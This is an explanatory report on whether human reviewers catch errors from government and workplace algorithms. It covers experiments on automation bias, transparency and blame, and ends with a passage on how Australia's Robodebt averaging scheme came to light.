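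An agency's records rarely show whether reviewers are checking a system's output or deferring to it. In Catalonia, prison staff review the output of RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, by pressing one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend turn out to be correct. But even a very careful reviewer would agree with nearly all of the outputs if most prisoners get low scores and deserve them.

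Experimenters get round the problem by using tasks with known answers. Typically, a participant gives an answer, sees some advice and then gives a final answer, and the advice is sometimes wrong. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Possible automation bias | Correct rejection |

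People may reject good advice from software because they are confident in their own answer, whatever they think of software. To check whether they treat software differently, researchers can give a second group the same advice and attribute it to a human expert. If both groups follow it equally often, the problem is how people use advice in general. Far fewer experiments test the effect of opacity, which requires giving everyone the same advice but telling only some people how the software produced it.

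### Flat prices and a hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four such experiments with 3,800 people in total, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of flats in Manhattan with the help of a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature, such as $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw these figures and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but chose the flats so that both versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one.

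The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model to help them. For each flat, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature model's formula were best at guessing its predictions, but on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden.

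The last flat was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms because it did not account for how many bedrooms they served. A good reviewer would have cut the price a lot, but people who could see the formula cut it less than people who could not. Judging by the reported test statistics, the gap was about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. It was about 0.35 in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the American median. On a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly in either experiment.

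Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. They also suspected an anchoring effect, in which people who understood the formula correctly guessed that the model would predict a very high price and had that number in mind when making an estimate. People who couldn't see the formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they started from a lower number.

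The two later experiments support this explanation. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats themselves before learning there was a model, and the gap disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, dropped the guessing stage and showed half of the participants a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, participants who saw the formula once again corrected the model less than those who did not, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With it, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

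People corrected the hidden model more, probably because they had less on the screen to distract them. Nothing in the results suggests that secrecy made them suspicious, so the finding does not clearly support the attraction claim. The hidden model was also a short sum that anyone could have followed, so the experiments tested secrecy and not technical opacity. Adding features made the model more complex but had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes.

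The researchers could design their trick flats only because they had read the formula and seen how much weight it gave bathrooms. Openness therefore helped people test the whole system, though it slightly hindered those reviewing single outputs. An agency could help testers without hindering reviewers by publishing the formula but showing it to caseworkers only on request.

### When an algorithm seems too simple

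A group at the University of Cologne surveyed 450 students, and about 95% said they would want to know how an algorithm worked before using its advice on a management task. The same class then chose which spare parts to stock, with advice from a simple procedure that always gave the best answer. Students who received an explanation of the procedure followed it less often than those who did not. *Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in a forecasting task, where explaining a simple but optimal method improved people's understanding of it but made them use it less.

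In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether the simplicity was to blame. They asked 509 online participants to forecast demand for ten products. Participants saw a chart of the last ten periods, made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. All participants received the same advice. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced it, and another learned that the algorithm averaged the ten periods. The third group read an explanation of a neural network, including the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast. Both explanations were true because the researchers had built a network that gave the same forecasts as the average.

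They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (advice − initial forecast)

Suppose a participant first forecasts 600 units and the algorithm forecasts 800. If the participant then revises to 700, they have moved 100 of the 200 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. This measure is better than checking how close people end up to the advice. A person who moves from 780 to 790 and a person who moves from 600 to 790 both finish 10 units away from it, but their weights are 0.5 and 0.95.

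The table applies each group's average weight to the example and adds two of the experiment's other results.

| What participants knew | Average weight on advice | Revised forecast in the example | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Average error of final forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that an algorithm made the forecast | 49.3% | 699 | 3.7 | 111 units |
| It took an average | 36.5% | 673 | 6.4 | 135 units |
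| It was a neural network | 55.6% | 711 | 4.6 | 107 units |

Participants who thought the forecasts came from a neural network gave them 19 percentage points more weight than participants who thought they came from an average. The people who understood the advice best performed worst, and everyone would have done better by following it more closely, because its average error was only 66 units.

Haubitz and colleagues also asked the two groups with explanations to rate the method from 1 (too simple for the task) to 7 (too complex), with 4 meaning "appropriate". Below 4, each step up the scale went with about 15 percentage points more weight on the advice. Above 4, the weight rose only slightly, and that rise could easily have been chance. People therefore penalised a method that seemed too simple, but not one that seemed too complex. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) reported this pattern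 from a set of experiments in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, the published version of the research, and called it a "plateau curve". Once the analysis accounted for how people perceived the method, it no longer mattered which of the two methods they had read about.

Participants rated the method after finishing their forecasts, so some who had ignored the advice may have justified themselves by calling the method too simple. The difference between the groups' average weights doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

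The plateau gives more support to the deflection claim. If caseworkers behave like these participants, they will dispute a points table's answer but accept the same answer from a neural network. But the participants never received bad advice, so their resistance to the average was algorithm aversion rather than vigilance. It remains unclear whether they would have been slower to notice a faulty neural network.

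It is also unclear how general the penalty for simplicity is. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight participants gave to advice from the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one. Perhaps a regression with dollar amounts looks sophisticated enough to follow, while an average looks like something anyone could calculate.

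### Being able to change the output

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Everyone got the same model, which worked out a separate contribution for each factor, such as temperature, and added the contributions up. The "white-box" group also saw charts of these contributions, which together disclosed the whole rule, while the "black-box" group did not. Both groups learned that the model was wrong by about 80 bikes on average.

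Of these participants, 180 had to decide once, before making 20 paid predictions, whether to use the model at all. Similar shares chose to use it in the white-box group, who had seen inside it (63.9%), and the black-box group, who had not (60.2%). Letting participants change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised the share much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%.

The study had too few participants for the small effect of the charts to be good evidence that transparency has no effect. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The white-box group also made slightly smaller errors (109 bikes against 116), but Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed nearly 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect of that size. Willingness to use a model also differs from willingness to check it.

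No experiment described so far covers the case that probably worries people most, a trained official reviewing faulty outputs from a model that nobody can understand. The flat-price and bike experiments hid models that were easy to understand once disclosed, and the Cologne neural network gave only good advice. The experiments do suggest that opacity has modest effects on lay reviewers, and that the direction of these effects depends on how cluttered the screen is and what kind of method people expected.

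### Similar mistakes with human advice

There is much more research on how people review automated advice in general. Most of it doesn't vary opacity, so it can show whether human review works but not whether it works better or worse for opaque systems.

Part of the problem arises with human advice as well as with software. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They followed the prediction about equally often whether it came from a human expert or an algorithm, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source made no significant difference. A third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a national scandal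 over childcare benefits. They showed neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice, possibly because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise found that people gave about the same weight to a hidden model and a supposed human expert.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, did find that people treated recommendations from a model and from a person differently. They asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict American school students' rankings in a maths test from short profiles. Participants could take recommendations from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Participants also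 followed the model more closely, even though the researchers had made the two sets of recommendations almost identical.

More worryingly, the 184 participants who could adjust recommendations were less likely to change those with large errors than those with small ones. When they did change a very wrong recommendation, they tended to change it by less, although human monitors are meant to correct such errors. Participants showed this pattern with both human and automated recommendations.

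A likely reason is that participants saw only the nine profile facts that the model used. The model's largest errors would mostly have been for students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and participants could not have identified those students from what was on the screen. Paying closer attention could not have helped much, and an explanation of the model would not have helped.

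The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Technical opacity could therefore lead people to correct fewer errors, because finding out why a complex model gave its output takes longer, but the experiment did not test this.

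### West Point cadets and the public

Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

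In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate automation bias because they include many trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that 8.3% of the cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's showed automation bias.

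They also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This is harder to believe. They count people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The analysis also has about as many trials as it would if it included every easy trial with AI advice. So the rejections appear to include cases where people already had the right answer, the AI confirmed it and they kept it. The true rate of aversion could be much lower.

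The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but training is only one possible explanation. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task in practice, although the adjusted estimates account for that.

Participants in this experiment did not see how the AI system worked, but they were told whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the system was well tested, while members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate either way. Reviewers can therefore respond to evidence about a system's reliability without seeing inside it, which is encouraging for the oversight of opaque models. The information about testing did not help participants here, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice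 was right. Outside an experiment, it would be useful only if somebody had tested the system properly.

### Experienced staff and faulty scores

Professional decision-makers often have more information than a nine-item profile. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied admissions staff at a selective American university that used a model to help them decide which applications to read closely. The model combined many decision trees, as Rotterdam's welfare model did, and gave each applicant a score from 1 to 10.

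The researchers trained two versions on slightly different past data. The versions were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, staff saw a randomly chosen version's score. If staff were deferring to the scores, applicants would have done noticeably better when staff saw the higher of their two scores.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% when staff saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects much larger than one percentage point. Since only about 4% of these applicants got in, a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that staff automatically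 followed the score, but not a smaller influence that would still matter to an applicant.

The staff may have caught misleading scores, or they may have paid little attention to any of them. Their instructions described the score as a rough guide to where to focus, and they also had essays and recommendation letters that the models' scores did not fully capture. The result is weak evidence about how a caseworker would act when a manager expects a reason for every override.

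Better evidence of people catching errors comes from Allegheny County, whose child-protection model was unusually open to outsiders. Lee and colleagues summarise research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues on a period when the tool showed some incorrect scores to the staff who screen calls about possible abuse or neglect. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could do this without working through the model's dozens of inputs, because they knew what the caller had reported and could notice that the score did not fit.

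Another study of the same county, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, found that the staff's decisions also reduced a racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated calls about Black and white children, and the staff narrowed it to 9%.

Discretion can also make decisions worse. Alex Albright studied a Kentucky reform that recommended a default bail decision based on a risk score. Judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Someone who only counted overrides would have mistaken this for diligent review.

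Simple tools don't always sway officials, either. In the Wisconsin experiment that randomised whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, the score had little overall effect on their decisions. Virginia's judges did respond to a risk score for sentencing, but they were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. The staff who saw an admissions score from many decision trees and the Wisconsin judges who saw a nine-factor points table both mostly decided as they would have without them. The settings are too different to compare properly, but there is no obvious sign that complexity determines how much officials defer. It seems to matter more whether officials have useful information that the software lacks and permission to act on it.

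### Ben Green's case against relying on human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green argued that people generally cannot provide the required oversight. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and may introduce their own biases. Explaining the algorithm does not reliably fix this, as the flat-price experiments also suggest.

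Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. A legislature might refuse to let an unreliable model decide who loses a benefit, but accept the same model if an official has to approve each result. The official's presence makes the model look safe without making it more accurate. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the official when something goes wrong. On this account, human review is another procedural check that can take the place of examining the system itself. It could help opaque models most, because an official's approval seems to make up for the missing explanation.

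Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public or its representatives could then reject that justification.

The Allegheny research is probably the best empirical reply. Many of the discouraging results come from laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks with no more information than the software had, whereas Allegheny's experienced screeners noticed wrong scores during their normal work. This shows that human review can work, but Green's proposal already allows for that. An agency could justify its safeguard with evidence like Allegheny's, but not by merely assuming that its staff will do equally well. Lee and colleagues cite Green and warn against reading their results as an endorsement of human review in general.

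Another reply is that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists others, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, and slowing the process down. A claimant may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to somebody even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does little to justify letting an agency use a less accurate model because people are involved, which is the practice Green objects to.

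Lawmakers have also started to ask for more than having a person present. The EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet, and a provider could meet many of them without anyone measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes.

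Agencies could measure how well their staff check automated outputs without much difficulty. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A benefits agency could add some outputs it knows are wrong to its caseworkers' queue, count how many they catch, and correct the rest before they affect anyone. It could also add outputs it knows are correct and count how many they reject. If agencies ran the test on both points tables and neural networks, they would also get the comparison that the laboratory experiments lack.

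## Public blame and news attention

Auditors and caseworkers check systems as part of their job, but the public and the press need a reason to look into one. Someone has to notice a harm, connect it to a system, and be angry enough to complain, sue or call a reporter.

Opacity can get in the way at any of these points. Job applicants, for example, may not know that software rejected them. Someone who does notice a harm may blame the clerk who signed the letter. Psychologists have mostly studied the anger, because they can simply tell participants that a harm occurred and what caused it. Their experiments therefore reveal very little about how people notice harm, which is probably where secrecy matters most.

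### Eight studies of outrage

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), most participants read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Half read that a human-resources (HR) specialist rated applications from one to five stars and gave women fewer stars than men, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm did this. The table gives the main comparison in each study, on a scale from 0 to 100 unless noted.

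| Study | Participants analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Human | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 Americans | Prejudice behind the ratings | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 770 Americans | Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 458 Americans | Outrage at the company | 65 | 60 | Not significant |
| 4 | 211 Americans | Blame, anger and wish to punish the company | 54 | 60 | Significant, but not reported in this form |
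| 5 | 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage, from 1 to 7 | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 783 people in the US and Canada | Outrage, from 1 to 7 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 737 Americans | Outrage at a human-like or a machine-like algorithm | 52 (both) | No human version | None |
| 8 | 225 men in the US and Canada | Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

Bigman and colleagues call the gap an "algorithmic outrage deficit". They argue that people get angry at discrimination partly because they see prejudice behind it, and that they see less prejudice in software. In the second study, the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for how prejudiced the HR specialist or algorithm seemed to participants.

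The sixth study tested this explanation more directly by changing who had written the software. Outrage averaged 5.83 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, about the same as for a human culprit, and 4.96 when they worked for a company run by women and known for equal pay. The seventh study fits the explanation less well, because describing the algorithm as having tastes and opinions made it seem 13 points more prejudiced but didn't make participants angrier.

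The deficit is probably real but modest, and people were still angry at the algorithm. In the second and sixth studies, the first batch of participants showed no significant difference in outrage, and the researchers then recruited more. This can produce false positives, though they registered the additions publicly and the results survived a statistical correction. Five further experiments also found a deficit, including one with about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, where it was 0.26 standard deviations.

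It is also unclear how much of the deficit carries over to the company. Before participants in the third study heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at the company that used an algorithm (24) than at the one that used a person (11). The news then raised their anger by 41 points at the first company and 49 at the second, which left the two roughly level. An employer might therefore gain nothing overall from being able to blame software.

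The liability result is less dramatic than it looks. Participants in the eighth study judged a lawsuit for intentional discrimination, and all three questions were about intent or prejudice. Someone who thinks software has no intentions could reasonably give lower answers. American law also allows some claims against practices that unintentionally disadvantage women, but the study did not ask about those.

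The Norwegian study came closest to measuring demand for oversight. Participants said whether the company should apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women, and their answers did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the person as decision-maker. With 155 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Workers who said they knew more about AI also showed a larger outrage deficit, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the deficit.

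### Four studies that found the reverse

Yochanan Bigman also worked on a conference poster that reached the opposite conclusion about prejudice. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants in total. People thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. The abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't describe the scenarios, so the poster deserves less weight than the eight studies, but the same result in four studies is hard to dismiss as chance.

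The findings may differ because people judge software by whoever they imagine behind it. In Bigman's sixth study, changing the programmers moved perceived prejudice from 3.79 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale, a bigger shift than the one between the algorithm and the person. Participants who pictured sexist programmers behind the algorithm and an ordinary HR employee as the human alternative could well have judged the algorithm more harshly. The discrimination may also have looked more deliberate in some scenarios than in others, since it is harder to imagine an innocent reason for an HR specialist marking down women for years than for a person making one bad decision.

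No study has tested the two explanations against each other. The seventh study showed that even if people see more sexism in an algorithm, they may not be more outraged by it.

### Do officials escape blame?

Critics of automated decisions often worry that officials will use software to deflect blame. A judge who follows a risk score can point to it if the defendant commits another crime, while a judge who ignores it has to explain why. This would give judges a selfish reason to defer to the score, on top of any automation bias.

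Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether using an algorithm protects officials from blame. Americans read about a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the driver then killed a pedestrian. In different versions of the story, the judge either decided alone or received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and then followed or rejected that advice.

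In an experiment with 2,765 people, participants blamed a judge who followed an algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. Rejecting the algorithm increased blame by about 6%. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they placed on the judge. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, the increases were smaller and no longer significant, so the safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

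Ozer and colleagues suggest that people thought judges who followed the software were failing to use their own judgement. Their analysis attributes about two thirds of the extra blame in the second experiment to this, but the estimate is shaky because the extra blame itself could have been due to chance. Their results also don't show that judges feel free to disagree with a score. Judges may believe that following the software shields them from blame even if voters don't, and the judges' belief is what affects their decisions.

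Studies of public agencies disagree with one another:

- In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people and found that they held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff.
- In China, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 people and found that they blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or helped with it.

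The Netherlands and China differ in how freely people criticise the government, among other things. The childcare-benefits scandal may also have taught the Dutch participants not to accept software as an excuse. The Dutch experiment was about discrimination, while the Chinese one was about administrative errors.

The Dutch survey's more relevant finding for opacity is that people assigned more responsibility to a public body that had developed its algorithm in-house than to one that had got it from outside. Buying from a vendor can also bring trade-secret claims, as the Houston teachers discovered, so an agency that outsources may be both harder to examine and held less responsible, regardless of how complex the software is.

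People can also shift blame towards the software. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a press summary, describes an experiment on cases such as racist photo-tagging. Participants who saw an AI system as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more, and to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame. This shift benefits the company, because software can't be fined or voted out.

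### What happens when the system explains itself

Almost all of the outrage experiments compare software with people. None compares a points table with a neural network, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether the public reacts differently to simple and complex systems. If perceived prejudice drives anger, a hand-written rule might provoke more anger because a particular official chose to penalise somebody, whereas a trained model's builders can say that the pattern came from the data. This would support the claim that opacity deflects oversight, but it is a guess that none of these studies tested.

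In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) told 209 Americans about an AI system that had rejected a job applicant. One group got no reason, another read that the applicant lacked experience, and a third read that the applicant was rejected because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

The innocent explanation did not significantly change how much participants blamed anyone. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system. A second experiment involved 406 people and a hospital system that gave low priority to a woman with heart-attack symptoms. Participants again blamed the developer most when the explanation was sexist. The patient's death had more effect on how much they blamed the hospital.

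People therefore punished the humans behind a system when an explanation revealed something bad, but didn't punish the system for being opaque. An organisation with something to hide would do better to say nothing, and an agency might draw the same lesson from Austria's jobseeker model. The finding supports the claim that opacity deflects oversight, though it concerns secrecy more than technical opacity, since the explanations were a sentence long and participants learned nothing about how complicated the system was. The first experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the innocent explanation.

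General explanations of how algorithms work seem to do much less. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 716 people judged a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Some read that such algorithms learn from past human decisions and repeat their biases, but this had little or no effect on their views. Most participants thought the algorithm was unfair anyway. Those who found it more unfair were more likely to want it redesigned or banned. This is some evidence that disapproval leads to demands for action, although the same people may simply dislike hiring software.

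### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program"

Journalists and agencies can also choose among several names for the same software. The two studies in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested whether this choice matters by changing only the term used to describe a system. The term affected how complex, fair and trustworthy people thought the system was.

The public can therefore react to complexity that a system doesn't have. A newspaper may make a points table seem more mysterious by calling it "AI", while an agency may make a neural network seem dull by calling it "a computer program". Stanford's medical centre similarly made its vaccine rules sound complex. But these studies measured impressions of a system, not anger after it had hurt someone, so they don't show which word would produce more complaints.

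Terminology is also a problem for the outrage experiments. Bigman's first two studies used the phrase "unsupervised self-learning AI system", which may suggest that the company had little control over the result. If the studies had used "scoring formula" instead, participants might have asked who wrote it.

### Whether generative AI crowds out older systems

In a 2024 essay for the website Lawfare, *The Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About*, Human Rights Watch argued that excitement about generative AI was overshadowing algorithms that already decided whether people could afford food, housing and health care. The essay contrasts two events of November 2023, the OpenAI leadership crisis and Britain's first AI safety summit, with Universal Credit, the British benefits system. Universal Credit calculates payments largely automatically and, according to the essay, often gets people's incomes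 wrong. Families have gone hungry or fallen behind on rent as a result.

The argument is plausible, but the essay supports it with examples, not a count of news stories. It also compares old systems with new ones rather than simple systems with complex ones. The systems it describes as neglected include a benefits calculation and the "elaborate" fraud-detection models that European governments run on large amounts of personal data. If generative AI does draw attention away from older software, complicated risk models lose attention as well as simple formulas.

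Generative AI may well get more attention than benefit algorithms, but it is much harder to establish that it reduces the attention those algorithms would otherwise get. Interest in AI could also make editors more willing to run a story about a welfare model. The essay itself cites an investigation by *Le Monde* of the French family-benefits score, which appeared about a year after ChatGPT's release. The press reports on DUO's student-grant profile also came after ChatGPT. These cases show that reporters had not abandoned the subject, but not how many more stories they might otherwise have written.

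Politicians also paid some attention to older systems. The American executive order of October 2023 dealt with generative AI, but it also called for guidance on automating benefits such as food assistance. Human Rights Watch complained that the order set no firm limits on uses such as predictive policing.

Content analysis, in which researchers sort a large sample of articles by subject, could help settle the question. An early example, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), examined eight months of British news about AI and found that nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. News about AI was therefore already following companies' announcements years before ChatGPT, and companies don't make announcements about old benefits calculators. But a 2018 study can't show how generative AI affected coverage afterwards.

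Searching for articles about "AI" also biases the result, because it leaves out coverage of automated systems that doesn't use the term. British newspapers wrote a great deal about Universal Credit, but mostly in stories about welfare cuts and late payments, and such a search would miss nearly all of them. A fairer test would start from a list of systems in use, search for each by name and compare the number of stories before and after November 2022. Researchers would then have to separate articles that examined the software from those that only mentioned the programme it served.

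The people affected don't always need more attention to the software. Kevin De Liban, a legal-aid lawyer who successfully challenged an Arkansas algorithm for allocating home care, told Human Rights Watch that trying to fix an algorithm can distract from the policy behind it. When Arkansas introduced the algorithm, it also cut the maximum amount of care from 56 hours a week to 46, a change people could understand without seeing the code.

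## How public-sector failures came to light

In the five public-sector failures below, the harm took from a few hours to eleven years to come to light. The authorities then took between a few days and about three years to stop. The two delays can have different causes, because a government can't act on a harm until someone reports it, and may then ignore years of newspaper coverage.

All five cases became scandals, so they cannot be used to estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. They show what outsiders needed to know before they could object, and whether difficulty in understanding the software was much of an obstacle.

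### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, describes a short rule-based system:

1. take the person's income for the year from tax records;
2. divide it equally among the 26 fortnights of the year;
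3. compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits;
4. if the average is higher, ask the person for evidence that they reported correctly;
5. if they don't provide it, demand repayment.

Averaging income works only for people with steady pay. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns $650 to every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, the system calculates an overpayment of (650 − 150) × 0.5 = $250 for each fortnight on benefits and bills the worker for 13 × 250 = $3,250, although the worker owes nothing.

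Averaging is simple enough for a minister to understand in a minute, but the proposal that went to the cabinet's budget committee in March 2015, one of 51 from the social-services portfolio, didn't mention it. The ministers who approved the scheme therefore had no way to see how it worked. The proposal also left out a legal problem. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services had received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found that a senior manager at Human Services, the separate department developing the scheme, knew about the objection.

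Robodebt began as a pilot and grew quickly in 2016, until Human Services was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year. Some of the alleged debts dated from 2010–11, so people had to find old payslips. Still, many of them could tell the figures were wrong. They compared letters online, and volunteers collected their stories on a website called Not My Debt. By the end of 2016, critics had identified averaging as the cause and were asking whether it was lawful.

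Outsiders worked out what was wrong with Robodebt about 18 months after the pilot, but the government took nearly three more years to stop it. This was partly because the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and concluded that April that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The Royal Commission found that officials had given the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but falsely explained that the scheme had since changed and the advice no longer applied. The Ombudsman could have taken independent legal advice, but technical skill would not have exposed the lie about the advice from the department's own lawyers.

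Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in some cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department chose not to appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. Neilson (2023) reports in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that lawyers at Social Services sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful.

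Victoria Legal Aid, which provides publicly funded lawyers, finally forced the government to act by bringing two test cases. The government's top legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, warned in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averages alone, and it conceded the second test case in the Federal Court. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Royal Commission credited advocates and activists with drawing attention to the scheme for years while the government often ignored them.

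By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, as The New Daily (2023) reports. A $1.2 billion settlement in 2020 consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts, with $112 million in compensation. Claimants returned to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further $548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that $475 million of this will go to about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each, and that the scheme has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion. The payments are due before the end of 2026, and the government plans to exempt them from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

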